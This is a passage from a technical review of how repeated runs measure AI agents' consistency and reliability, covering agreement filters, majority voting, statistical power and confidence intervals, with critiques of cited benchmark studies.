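|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | +16.5 | +6.8 | −0.5 | +11.2 |
| Medium | +34.3 | +15.0 | +6.4 | +6.7 |
| Hard, original grading | −4.2 | +8.9 | −5.8 | −5.6 |
| Hard, more lenient grading | +11.5 | +16.1 | +9.7 | +8.9 |

Nearly all these gaps are well below the overall ones, so difficulty accounts for much of the original link. The partial correlation between the number of sequences and accuracy, which adjusts for difficulty, was −0.49 for Gemini, −0.16 for GPT-5 and Llama, and 0.01 for Claude. A correlation of −0.16 explains less than 3% of the remaining variation.

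Mehta attributes Claude's result to a ceiling effect. Claude answered more than 90% of easy questions correctly whether or not its actions varied, which left little room for a difference in accuracy. The adjustment for difficulty may also be slightly too strict, because each model's own accuracy makes up a quarter of the difficulty measure.

The reversal on hard questions depends on the grading rule. The original rule accepted an answer only if it contained the reference answer or was contained in it, so it rejected "Pasek and Paul" when the reference was "Pasek & Paul". A more lenient rule, which counts shared words, removed the reversal for all three models.

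Consistent behavior was still a poor guide to correctness on hard questions. In 61 cases a model handled a hard question consistently, and the original rule marked the majority answer wrong in 52 of them. An annotator judged about 30% of those 52 answers to be correct but worded differently. Even with those counted as correct, the majority answer was wrong in about 60% of the 61 cases.

### Consistently wrong tasks

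A task is consistently wrong if an agent's runs agree and fail. For HotpotQA, Mehta applies the term to questions where the runs produce at most two different action sequences and the majority answer is wrong. Mehta reports that these questions account for 61% of Claude's errors and 25% of Llama's. The figures below for the other two models are calculated from the published counts.

| Model | Questions with a wrong majority answer | Share of these with at most two sequences | Share of all questions with at most two sequences |
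|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.5% | 61% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 19.5% | 46% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28.3% | 32% | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22.0% | 25% | 31% |

Claude was somewhat less consistent in its errors (61%) than across all questions (78%, last column). Even so, a developer who reviewed only the questions on which Claude's actions varied would miss most of its errors.

Consistent errors are especially hard to notice in coding, where a wrong patch can look like finished work. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) ran four models five times on each of 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The table shows how many tasks had a patch submitted in all five runs but none of the patches passed the tests.

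| Model | Tasks | Share of the model's failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33 | 80% |
| GPT-5 | 19 | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7 | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 | 16% |

Gemini's failures were easier to spot because it submitted nothing in 30% of its runs.

One task concerned Astropy, a Python library for astronomy, which silently converted certain arrays to another type when a user added them to a table. The correct fix was to remove the conversion. Claude misread the task as adding a warning while keeping the conversion, and failed in all five runs, taking 30 to 50 steps in each. GPT-5 misread the task in the same way and also failed five times, taking about seven steps per run.

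In Mehta's study, a model's wrong patches for the same task had an average textual overlap of between 0.18 and 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the model. That is lower than Mehta's description of them as nearly identical suggests. Patches for different tasks overlapped by only 0.01, but they change unrelated code and would differ anyway. The Astropy case is clearer evidence of a repeated misreading.

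Such misreadings are hard to prevent with a simple instruction. When Mehta told the models to explain the bug and their planned fix before editing, Claude's pass rate fell from 65.2% to 64.8% and GPT-5's rose from 44.4% to 46.0%.

On a hard benchmark, consistent failure can be the most common result. *Capable but Unreliable* uses data from Toolathlon, a benchmark on which 22 models attempted 108 tasks three times each. All three runs failed for 65% of model-task pairs and all three succeeded for 12.5%, so when the three outcomes agreed, they were about five times as likely to be failures as successes.

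### Agreement as a filter and as a vote

A team that runs an agent three times can accept the majority answer or accept an answer only if all three runs agree. Mehta simulated both policies with the HotpotQA runs, comparing final answers instead of action sequences.

| Model | Accuracy of one run | Majority of three | Accuracy when all three agree | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 75.6% | 87.2% | 53.8% |
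| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 82.2% | 87.8% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 80.1% | 88.1% | 55.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 72.3% | 73.4% | 64.7% |

Voting added 0 to 2 points, while the filter added 6 to 14 for three of the four models. But the filter does this by leaving questions unanswered, and never corrects an answer. Out of 100 questions, a single run of Claude gives about 82 right answers and 18 wrong ones. The filter gives 54 right and 8 wrong, and leaves 38 unanswered. A single run would have answered about 27 of those 38 correctly.

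If leaving a question unanswered does neither good nor harm, filtering Claude's answers is worthwhile only when a wrong answer does more than about 2.5 times as much harm as a right answer does good. Handing the unanswered questions to a person recovers some right answers but takes up that person's time, so the calculation has to include both.

The filter hardly helped Gemini. Mehta attributes this to a high rate of consistently wrong questions relative to questions on which Gemini's actions varied but its majority answer was right. The published counts don't support this. Gemini was consistently wrong on 9% of questions and had varied actions but a correct majority answer on 14%. For GPT-5, where the filter worked, the shares were 9% and 7.5%. A more likely explanation is that Gemini often reached the same wrong answer through different sequences of actions. In that case, counting its distinct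 action sequences would help detect errors that comparing its answers would miss.

#### Why voting helps so little

Voting favors the answer the agent gives most often. If there are only two possible answers, taking the majority of three runs raises a 60% chance of being right to 65%, but lowers a 40% chance to 35%. Across a benchmark, these gains and losses partly cancel out.

Mehta contrasts the small gains for agents with the gains of 5 to 17 points that earlier research found on reasoning problems that a model answers in a single response. Mehta suggests that agents gain less because an early mistake, such as searching for the wrong person, commits an agent to the wrong path for the rest of the run.

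Voting can also give poor results without any such path. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026), two small models answered 198 graduate-level science questions from the GPQA Diamond benchmark at least 64 times each. Voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 57% of questions for one model and 66% for the other, although it raised their overall accuracy by 3 and 4 points.

A signal that identifies errors very well may still not help to correct them. Sethi (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Correction*, tested a small model on 30 tasks in a text-based simulation of a house. For each proposed action, a checking program asked the model again with three reworded prompts, and it replaced the action if fewer than half the replies matched. The level of agreement separated successful from failed attempts almost perfectly. But the agent completed the same 11 tasks with or without the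 checks, and the checks more than quadrupled the number of model calls.

### How well agreement detects failures

Mehta also used consistency to rank questions by how likely the majority answer was to be wrong. The ranking was measured by AUROC, which is the same as the AUC in the flight-delay study. It is the chance that a question with a wrong majority answer ranks above one with a right majority answer, so guessing gives 0.5. The scores were 0.62 for Claude, 0.69 for GPT-5, 0.71 for Llama and 0.78 for Gemini.

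An alarm based on Claude's answers caught 64% of its errors, but only 24% of the alarms were correct, compared with about 17% for alarms raised at random. The alarm for Gemini caught 54% of errors, and 72% of its alarms were correct. These figures are probably a little too favorable, because Mehta chose the best measure for each model using the same questions that produced the figures.

#### Comparison with stated confidence

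Asking the model how confident it is takes less compute than repeating runs. Mehta asked three models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 after each run on 100 of the questions. These ratings had AUROC scores of 0.48 to 0.55, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, while agreement between five runs scored 0.65 to 0.74. Combining the two signals did not improve on agreement alone.

Agreement does not always have such a clear advantage. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) compared the two signals for GPT-4.1-mini on 50 GPQA questions and found differences within the margin of error. For agents, Princeton University's summary of its measurements reports that stated confidence is closer to actual accuracy in recent models than in earlier ones, but no better at distinguishing successes from failures.

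#### Hard tasks and bad runs

A good AUROC may show only that a signal separates hard tasks from easy ones. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) gives the example of a model that passes easy tasks 90% of the time and hard ones 10% of the time, with equal numbers of each. A score based only on whether a task is hard has an AUROC of 0.90, but it can't distinguish a good run of a task from a bad run of the same task.

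Real coding agents produced a similar result. Shi and Assunção predicted failures of seven models on SWE-bench Verified, where each model had attempted each task once. Counting how many of 16 other models failed the task gave a score of 0.92. Programs that read the agent's trajectory scored about 0.62, and they did not measurably improve a prediction that already used the task's difficulty and the model's identity.

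Controlling for task difficulty can reverse a finding. Coding agents fail more often on longer runs overall, but this link largely reversed when *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) compared 19 agents on the same tasks.

Recognizing hard tasks is useful for a filter, which should send those tasks to a person. It is less useful for deciding when to retry, since another attempt can succeed after a bad run but will probably fail if the task is beyond the agent's ability.

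### Tool order, arguments and the grading rules

Agreement in actions might predict success even when a task has no single answer to compare. Yagubyan graded all 1,140 runs of the tool-calling study and compared success with tool-order similarity, the edit-distance measure described earlier. When the similarity between a model's runs of a task was at least 0.90, 90.2% of the runs were correct, compared with 61.2% when it was lower. The correlation between argument consistency and success was only 0.12 and not statistically significant. Yagubyan concludes that variation in arguments is harmless and that tool-order similarity can indicate reliability without a grader.

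Part of this result follows from the grading rules. A run counted as correct only if it called every tool listed for the task, its key arguments matched preset patterns, and its reply contained the expected content. At least one task also required the agent to call three tools in a fixed order.

For example, one task was to find Alice's email address and send her a message, and the list required the contact-lookup tool and the email tool. Suppose an agent used the contact-search tool instead of the lookup tool in five of its ten runs. Its tool-order similarity would be 0.72, and those five runs would fail, even if Alice received every message.

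The circularity is only partial, because an agent that always used the contact-search tool would be perfectly consistent and still fail every time.

The rules affect the finding on arguments too. In Alice's task, they check the recipient's address and whether the message mentions 3pm, so the rest of the wording can vary without causing a failure. The correlation is also imprecise. Even with data from all 114 pairs of model and task, a measured value of 0.12 would be compatible with a true correlation of up to about 0.3, close to the 0.32 that Yagubyan found for tool order. The data therefore don't show that arguments matter less than tool order.

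The analysis also compares models and tasks rather than individual runs, so it gives little support to Yagubyan's advice to check each run against a reference. Hard tasks and weak models may cause both varied tool sequences and failures.

*Capable but Unreliable* offers a less circular test. It judges success by Toolathlon's own checks and compares successful and failed runs of the same model on the same task. The successful runs used a set of tools closer to the one that other model families usually used when they succeeded. The average difference was only 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it was statistically clear across 488 model-task pairs. The difference emerged only late in the runs, so some agents may have turned to unusual tools after something had already gone wrong.

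### Consistency across different tasks

An agent can also be consistent in how it approaches different tasks. Banerjee and Raichura measured this in *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (August 2026), using 9,191 trajectories of coding agents. They described each trajectory by 12 numbers, such as its length and shares of edits and errors, and trained a program to predict success from them. They then calculated how much each number raised or lowered the prediction for a given trajectory.

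This gives every trajectory a list of 12 contributions. The consistency score is the average cosine similarity between these lists, which is 1 if the contributions follow the same pattern and around 0 if the patterns are unrelated.

| Agent's model | Across tasks | Within a task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.83 | 0.81 | 43% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.77 | 0.56 | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 0.81 | too few tasks | 25% |
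| Llama 405B | 0.07 | 0.35 | 26% |
| Llama 70B | 0.07 | 0.31 | 17% |
| Llama 8B | 0.09 | 0.32 | 15% |

GPT-4o and Llama 405B had almost the same success rate but very different consistency across tasks. Banerjee and Raichura take this as evidence that consistency and success are separate properties, but caution against relying on this one comparison. The data include only 116 GPT-4o trajectories, and all the Llama agents used the same scaffold, which may have influenced their behaviour.

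The size of the gap also depends on the method. When Banerjee and Raichura put the 12 numbers on a common scale and compared them directly, all six agents scored between 0.28 and 0.54, and the gap between the Llama agents and the others disappeared.

More data supports the difference between consistency within a task and consistency across tasks. All three Llama agents behaved more similarly when repeating a task than when moving to another one, and each within-task score covers at least 100 tasks.

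### When agreement is evidence about an answer

Agreement between runs is informative to the extent that runs agree more often on right answers than on wrong ones. The table shows this for Mehta's three-run filter and for GPT-4.1 in Ding's study. In Ding's study, agreement means that at least 80% of 50 answers to a GPQA question matched. The percentages follow from the published accuracy and coverage figures.

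| Model | Agreement when the answer is right | Agreement when it is wrong | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64% | 26% | 2.4 |
| GPT-5 | 61% | 32% | 1.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 67% | 41% | 1.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 83% | 71% | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66% | 62% | 1.1 |

Multiplying the initial odds that an answer is right by the ratio gives its odds of being right when the runs agree. If GPT-5 has an even chance of being right, agreement between three runs raises that chance to about 66%, provided the ratio also holds for the new questions. For GPT-4.1 and Gemini, agreement barely changes the odds. GPT-4.1's runs agreed on 77% of the GPQA results, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases.

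No measure of agreement can expose an error that a model repeats every time. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) cites research in which consistency-based detectors did worse than chance on such errors. Checking answers against a different company's model can miss some of these errors too. Ding found 14 questions that both GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got wrong. The two models chose the same wrong option on ten of them, about twice as many as chance would produce.

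A change that should not affect the answer can help to reveal whether a model's consistency comes from a habit. When Ding shuffled the answer options on 48 GPQA questions, GPT-4.1-mini's majority answer kept the same content on only 35% of the questions, and GPT-4.1's did on 56%. Part of each model's agreement across runs therefore reflected the position of an option rather than its meaning.

Agreement across runs is good evidence that an answer is correct if the agent's unanimous answers to similar questions have mostly been right when someone checked them, and if the answer stays the same under changes of this kind. Without such checks, matching answers or actions show only that the agent behaves consistently.

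## How many runs are needed, and under what conditions

The number of runs a test needs depends on its aim. A few runs of each task are often enough to estimate an agent's average score on a large benchmark, because good and bad luck on different tasks partly cancel out. Showing that one agent is better than another can take dozens of runs if the gap between them is small. Measuring how consistent an agent is on one task also takes dozens, because each run adds only a single pass or fail.

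### Estimating an average

Estimating an agent's success rate precisely on a single task takes many runs. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) ran each model 100 times against the same vulnerable system, and a success rate near 50% still had a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way. Halving that margin would take four times as many runs.

On a benchmark, the margin also depends on whether the result should describe only those tasks or others like them. For *T* tasks with *K* runs each, the standard error for tasks of the same kind is

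$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2/K}{T}},$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ and $\sigma_w^2$ are the variances between and within tasks, as in the intraclass correlation. For the benchmark's own tasks, $\sigma_b^2$ drops out.

*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) simulated 20 runs of each of 20 tasks, with an average success rate of 48%. The standard error of that average was 2.0 percentage points as an estimate for those 20 tasks and 7.3 points as an estimate for new tasks of the same kind. Treating the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks would give 2.5 points, about a third of the correct figure for new tasks. Even unlimited runs of each task would only reduce the 7.3 points to about 7.1, because the test would still cover just 20 tasks.

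### Showing that two agents differ

Statistical power is the chance that a test detects a difference of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80% power and accept a 5% chance of detecting a difference when there is none. Suppose two agents each complete a benchmark *n* times, each agent's total scores have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and the true gap between their mean scores is $\Delta$. The difference between their observed averages then has a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$.

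To count as significant, the observed difference must exceed 1.96 of these standard deviations. For that to happen 80% of the time, the true gap must lie another 0.84 above the threshold. Setting $\Delta$ equal to 2.8 standard deviations and solving for *n* gives

$$n=2\left(\frac{2.8\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2\approx\frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

Bjarnason and colleagues applied this calculation to the lowest, median and highest standard deviations in their SWE-bench Verified tests. The table gives the number of complete benchmark runs each agent would need.

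| True gap | Standard deviation 0.7 points | 1.5 points | 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 points | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At the median, detecting a gain of two points would take nine runs per agent, and a gain of one point would take 36. With two agents and 500 tasks, that means 9,000 and 36,000 attempts, respectively. Raising the power to 95% would increase the runs needed to detect the two-point gain from nine to 15 per agent.

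The smallest run counts in the table are too low for most users because the formula assumes the standard deviation $\sigma$ is known. If a researcher estimated $\sigma$ from the same two runs per agent, an ordinary t-test would detect the five-point gap only about 45% of the time. Estimating $\sigma$ from each task's results, as described earlier, is usually a better starting point than estimating it from a few totals.

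On a single task, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka needed far more runs. Their flight-delay scores had a standard deviation of 0.0104 between runs, and the widest gap between two agents using the same model was 0.0067 for GLM-5.3 and 0.0039 for GLM-5.3 Flash. The formula gives 39 runs per agent for the first gap and 113 for the second. Both counts are rough because the gaps are estimates. The 0.0039 gap has a margin of error of about 0.004, so those two agents may not differ. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka recommend basing the number of runs on the smallest difference that would change a decision.

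### How often a few runs give the wrong order

Picking the better agent can take far fewer runs than proving that the two agents differ. If the true gap is two points and scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points across runs, the weaker agent would come out ahead in 17% of comparisons with one run per agent, 5% with three, and 0.2% with nine. A team that can easily reverse its choice might stop at three runs per agent, while a paper that claims an improvement needs nine.

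Real comparisons have produced similar error rates. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka switched their three agents from GLM-5.3 Flash to the larger GLM-5.3, the average score rose by 0.0091, more than seven times its standard error. But if they had run each model only once, the smaller one would have scored higher 28% of the time. By the rule above, detecting the improvement takes about 21 runs of each model.

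Mehta found that single runs put four models in the wrong order 29.3% of the time. He drew one of the ten stored runs for each model on each HotpotQA question, ranked the models by accuracy, and repeated this 10,000 times. Any change in the order counted as an error, even if the best model still ranked first. Most errors probably came from two close pairs, Claude and GPT-5 (1.9 points apart) and Llama and Gemini (1.5 points apart).

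The published interval of 28.4% to 30.1% covers only the randomness of the 10,000 draws. Mehta took the ranking from all ten runs as correct, but the close pairs might have ranked differently on another set of 200 questions.

### Pairing by task

If two agents attempt the same tasks, subtracting their results task by task removes the variation caused by some tasks being harder than others. The standard error of the average difference is then the standard deviation of the per-task differences divided by $\sqrt T$, where $T$ is the number of tasks.

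Milletarì and Kundu used the Thinkingbox results to compare Qwen3.8-27B before and after extra training. On 104 booking tasks, accuracy rose from 53.4% (standard error 3.3 points) to 62.7% (standard error 3.5 points). If the two figures were treated as independent, the 9.3-point gain would have a standard error of 4.8 points and just miss statistical significance. The published standard error of the gain is only 1.1 points.

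That figure matches what variation between runs alone would produce, so it describes the gain on these particular tasks. The gain on new booking tasks is less certain because the training helped some tasks and harmed others.

Pairing runs by task can make even single runs useful when the effect is consistent. In *DeltaSelect* (Conn, 2026), a revised set of instructions for a coding agent cut the total cost of eight tasks by 58%, and every task became cheaper. If the revision had no effect on cost, all eight costs would have a 0.8% chance of moving in the same direction (2 × (1/2)⁸). The score rose by 5.9 points, with an estimated standard error of 5.9 points. One run per task was therefore enough to show a saving but not an improvement in quality.

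### Estimating consistency itself

Five runs are too few to tell much about how consistently an agent performs on a single task. The table lists every possible result, with the 95% Wilson interval for the true success rate and the range of true outcome consistency that the interval allows. The last column shows how often each result would occur if the true success rate were 80%.

| Passes in five runs | Measured score | Interval for the success rate | Possible true consistency | Chance at a true rate of 80% |
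|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 57–100% | 0.02–1 | 33% |
| 4 | 0.36 | 38–96% | 0–0.86 | 41% |
| 3 | 0.04 | 23–88% | 0–0.58 | 20% |
| 2 | 0.04 | 12–77% | 0–0.58 | 5% |
| 1 | 0.36 | 4–62% | 0–0.86 | 0.6% |
| 0 | 1 | 0–43% | 0.02–1 | 0.03% |

A task with a true success rate of 80% has a true outcome consistency of 0.36. In five runs, its measured consistency would be 1 about a third of the time and 0.04 about a quarter of the time. Even five passes out of five are compatible with an agent that fails more than 40% of the time. It takes 29 passes in a row to show with 95% confidence that an agent succeeds at least 90% of the time.

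The Wilson interval works even when every run succeeds or every run fails. Milletarì and Kundu warn that the common shortcut of putting the observed success rate into the variance formula gives a standard error of zero in these cases, although the true rate may not be 0% or 100%.

#### Resampling whole tasks

Resampling tasks gives a confidence interval for almost any consistency measure calculated over a whole benchmark. A program draws *T* tasks at random from the *T* tested, allowing repeats, keeps all the runs of each task it draws, and recalculates the score. It does this several thousand times, and the range containing the middle 95% of the scores is the interval.

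In the Princeton tests, GPT-5.5 had an outcome consistency of 0.83 on τ-bench. If each of the 26 tasks had three runs, resampling gives an interval of about 0.69 to 0.97, which includes Claude 3 Haiku's 0.76.

The program should not resample individual runs within a task, because drawing the same run twice would inflate the score. It also should not resample only the benchmark totals if the interval is meant to cover other tasks. *BC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of coding tasks for business software, resamples the totals of five runs and states that its interval reflects only variation between runs on a fixed set of tasks.

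Related tasks should be resampled together when calculating a confidence interval. *Same Patient, Different Order* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) ran two small models five times on each of 50 clinical tasks and compared the orders they issued, such as tests and referrals. For Llama-3.1-8B at a temperature of 0.05, the orders differed between runs on 11 of the 21 tasks where it issued any (52%). Treating the tasks as independent gave a confidence interval of 32% to 72%. But the tasks came from only three families of similar tasks, and resampling whole families widened the interval to 0% to 100%.

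#### Measures that depend on the number of runs

The share of tasks on which runs differ at least once grows with the number of runs, so Bellibatlu and colleagues also report the share of pairs of runs that differ, which can be compared across studies. At a temperature of 0.7, Llama's orders differed at least once on all 43 tasks where it issued any, but only 78% of pairs of runs differed.

Yagubyan tested whether ten runs give a stable measure of tool-order similarity. He split the runs of each model and task into two halves, scored each half separately, and correlated the two sets of scores. The correlation was 0.66, which he calls moderate, and he recommends at least 30 runs in future work.

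If 0.66 is the plain correlation between two halves of five runs each, the Spearman-Brown formula, which estimates the effect of adding more data, gives a stability of about 0.80 for a ten-run score and 0.92 for a 30-run score. These values also depend on how much the models and tasks in the study differ from one another, so they may not hold in other studies.

### More tasks or more runs

With a fixed budget, covering more tasks is the best way to estimate an average, but measuring consistency takes at least two runs of each task. Suppose an agent always passes half the tasks of a certain kind and has a 50% chance of passing each of the others on any run. The table shows the standard errors for about 1,000 total runs, with the outcome consistency score corrected for small numbers of runs.

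| Tasks and runs per task | Standard error of accuracy | Standard error of outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 × 1 | 1.4 points | cannot be estimated |
| 500 × 2 | 1.6 points | 0.039 |
| 333 × 3 | 1.8 points | 0.035 |
| 200 × 5 | 2.1 points | 0.039 |
| 50 × 20 | 3.7 points | 0.071 |

For this agent, three runs per task give the most precise consistency score, and two or five are almost as good. Using 20 runs on 50 tasks doubles the score's error but shows much more clearly which tasks are unreliable. Knowing this matters to a developer who wants to fix those tasks, or to a company that needs the agent for one job.

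Single-run results track the full benchmark score better on some tasks than on others. Conn examined published results for the 113 coding tasks in the DeepSWE benchmark, with four runs per task for each combination of model and reasoning effort. He repeatedly drew one run per combination and measured how well each task's results correlated with the full benchmark score. Only 22 tasks had a correlation of at least 0.5 in 95% of the draws.

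Choosing such tasks means fewer runs are needed to detect a change in accuracy. It would be a poor way to measure consistency, because it favors tasks whose results repeat well and would make an agent look steadier than it is.

### Temperature and seeds

Rabanser and colleagues tested at temperature zero where they could, which shows how much variation remains without deliberate sampling. Yagubyan used a temperature of 1.0 to measure agents as companies deploy them. A company that runs its agent at a higher temperature needs to test it at that setting, because temperature can make a large difference. When Bellibatlu and colleagues raised the temperature from 0.05 to 0.7, the share of run pairs with different orders rose from 8% to 29% for Qwen3-4B and from 33% to 78% for Llama.

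Even at temperature zero, other traffic on the server can change the result. Bellibatlu and colleagues sent the same request 20 times in each of 12 set-ups on a local machine and got identical text every time when the machine handled one request at a time. When other requests ran alongside, four of the 12 set-ups produced more than one version of the text. Fixing the random seed does not solve the problem, because five runs with the same seed are in effect one random draw repeated five times.

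A service may also ignore the requested settings. Mehta found that Gemini 3 Pro repeated the same actions in more than 99% of runs at a temperature of 0.7. The service applied the temperature properly only after he set a second sampling parameter, top-p, below 1. Without that change, the test would have overstated Gemini's consistency.

### Leftover state and lost runs

The formulas in this section require independent runs, so they can be invalid if files or database changes left by one run affect later ones. Even a correlation of 0.1 between runs' outcomes would mean that ten runs estimate the agent's average only about as precisely as five independent runs. Researchers can check for leftover changes directly. After 1,000 runs in which agents issued 189 service requests, Bellibatlu and colleagues checked the patient-record database and found that it still contained no service requests.

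An agent's measured success rate depends on whether runs that fail because of infrastructure are counted. If an agent passes nine runs and the tenth crashes, its success rate is 90% if the crash counts and 100% if it doesn't. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* deleted runs in which the model's service failed completely and retried them up to three times. Excluding these failures is reasonable for studying the agent, but a customer would still experience them.

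Runs that fail because of the agent should stay in the results. In four of the 156 GLM-5.3 runs in the flight-delay study, the agent delivered code that crashed during scoring. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka counted these runs as failed attempts. Hsu and colleagues recommend reporting how complete each run's record is, which would reveal missing data.

### Changes to the model service or the scaffold

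A hosted model can change without notice under the same name. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka tested GLM-5.3 a day after GLM-5.3 Flash, so a change in the service could have contributed to the difference between their results. They found no drift between the first and second halves of the GLM-5.3 runs, and an earlier test of both models on the same day had shown a similar gain. Alternating runs of the two models would have avoided most of the problem. *GardenBench* (2026) checks for such changes by sending the same prompts to the same models at the same time every day.

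Changing the scaffold can matter far more. Conn ran a GPT-5.6 model in OpenAI's Codex on eight tasks for which DeepSWE had published results with another scaffold. The Codex scores were 21 points higher than the published ones at low reasoning effort and 26 points higher at medium. Each Codex score came from one run per task, and an unchanged repeat at low effort scored 5.6 points lower, so the size of the difference is uncertain. The difference is still large enough that a published score cannot serve as the baseline for an agent in another scaffold.

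### Faulty answer keys

More runs do not correct a grading error. If an agent answers a question correctly 90% of the time, an answer key that marks the correct answer wrong raises its measured outcome consistency from 0.64 to nearly 1 and lowers its pass^k to nearly zero. An overly strict grader can instead lower measured consistency by failing correct runs over small differences in wording.

The grading rule can change accuracy substantially. In Mehta's HotpotQA tests, Claude scored 81.5% under the original rule and 43.6% when an answer had to match the reference exactly.

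### What a report should state

Consistency figures from different studies are comparable only if each report states:

- the number of tasks and of runs per task, and whether the researchers fixed these numbers in advance;
- the formula for each measure, including how it labels actions, whether it includes failed runs and whether it corrects for small numbers of runs;
- the agent's accuracy on the same runs;
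- an interval for each score, and whether it covers only the tested tasks or others like them;
- the model version, scaffold, tools, temperature, other sampling settings, service provider and dates of the runs;
- how the researchers reset the environment between runs;
- how many runs they lost, repeated or excluded, and by what rule;
- the grading method and any tasks with known errors;
- where to find the results of individual runs, so that others can recalculate the scores.

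## What repeated identical runs reveal about reliability in use

A company that deploys an agent needs to know how often it will fail on customers' requests. Repeated runs of a fixed test show only how the agent behaves on that test's tasks and under its conditions, and they reveal little about rare failures.

### Rare failures

Suppose an agent passes all *n* of its runs. If its true success rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of such a clean record is $p^n$. The lower 95% confidence limit is the success rate at which a clean record would still occur 5% of the time:

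$$p_{\text{low}}^{\,n}=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p_{\text{low}}=0.05^{1/n}.$$

Showing a success rate of at least $p$ with 95% confidence takes $n=\ln 0.05/\ln p$ runs without a failure. For 99%, $n$ is 298.1, which rounds up to 299 runs.

| Runs, all successful | True success rate is above |
|---|---|
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |
| 2,995 | 99.9% |

The previous section gave 57% for five passes because the Wilson interval uses a different approximation. When *n* is large and all *n* runs pass, the highest plausible failure rate is about 3/*n*. A single failure raises the number of runs needed to show 99% reliability from 299 to 473.

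Published demonstrations usually include far fewer runs. When OpenAI released Operator, its examples included creating a grocery list, which the agent did in ten out of ten attempts, according to Sherwood News. That result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%. Even an agent that succeeds 99% of the time would fail about ten times a day if it handled 1,000 requests daily.

#### Pooling runs across tasks

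If an agent passes all five runs on each of 60 tasks, those 300 clean runs show that its average failure rate on the tasks is below 1%. This holds even if some tasks are harder than others, but it doesn't hold for each task separately. An agent with a success rate of only 55% on one task could pass it five times by luck, and that task would add only 0.75 percentage points to the average failure rate.

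The 300 runs may show much less about how the agent will handle new requests. Suppose the 60 tasks are a random sample of real requests, and the agent always passes some kinds of request and always fails others. Repeating a task then adds no information, and passing all 60 tasks shows only that the agent can handle at least 95% of requests. Passing 300 different requests, each run once, would show that it can handle at least 99%.

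The test tasks must also resemble those the agent will meet in use. If 5% of real requests are of a kind missing from the test, and the agent fails half of those, it will fail at least 2.5% of all requests, however well it did on the test. Reliability engineers deal with this by specifying an operational profile, which describes how often a system faces each kind of demand. Rabanser and colleagues argue that agents have no fixed profile, because they may encounter any web page, tool or instruction. The Princeton scores therefore can't be converted into a failure rate in use. A company with a narrow application can estimate that rate more closely by testing the agent on a sample of its own past requests.

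Pooling also fails if someone picks the tasks after seeing the results. In the Thinkingbox tests, GPT-6 Astra passed 231 tasks in all 20 runs, for a total of 4,620 successful runs. Those runs can't be pooled to estimate reliability, because the tasks were selected for having no failures. A task with a 95% success rate still has a 36% chance of passing 20 times in a row.

### Robustness, calibration and harm severity

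Identical runs keep the wording, tools and data the same. Rabanser and colleagues therefore measure several other properties separately from consistency.

Robustness is how well performance holds up when conditions change. The Princeton score is accuracy under changed conditions divided by the original accuracy, capped at 1. The changes include rephrased requests, failed tool calls and new data formats.

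Calibration is how closely an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate. If a code-review agent's stated confidence is 90% but its warnings are right only 55% of the time, a team that acts on them automatically will block many sound changes.

Harm severity is how much damage an agent does when it breaks a rule. A language model rates each violation as low (a weight of 0.25), medium (0.5) or high (1) severity, and the score is 1 minus the average weight of the worst violation in each offending run. The score doesn't measure how often violations happen, so the researchers multiply the average weight by the share of runs with a violation to get the overall risk. The reviewer on PREreview objected that nobody had fully established how reliably the model judges harm.

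### Changing the request or the environment

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) combines repeated runs with altered requests and deliberate tool faults. The benchmark has 20 short tasks in simulated scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Gupta tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o in two scaffolds, at three levels of alteration, with and without faults. Each model ran every task twice per setting, for a total of 480 runs per model.

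Gemini's success rate fell from 96.9% with the original requests to 88.1% at the highest level, which combined paraphrases with irrelevant details and mid-task corrections. The paper labels some of these figures pass^2, but they are ordinary success rates, because they match 155 and 141 successes in 160 runs and don't match any whole number of pairs.

Gupta also advises readers to expect 70–80% success in production from an agent that scores 90% on a benchmark. A nine-point drop on 20 simulated tasks is too little evidence for such a general rule. The comparison of fault types is also weak. Agents succeeded in 98.75% of runs when tools timed out and 93.75% when a service limited the rate of calls, a difference of four runs out of 80.

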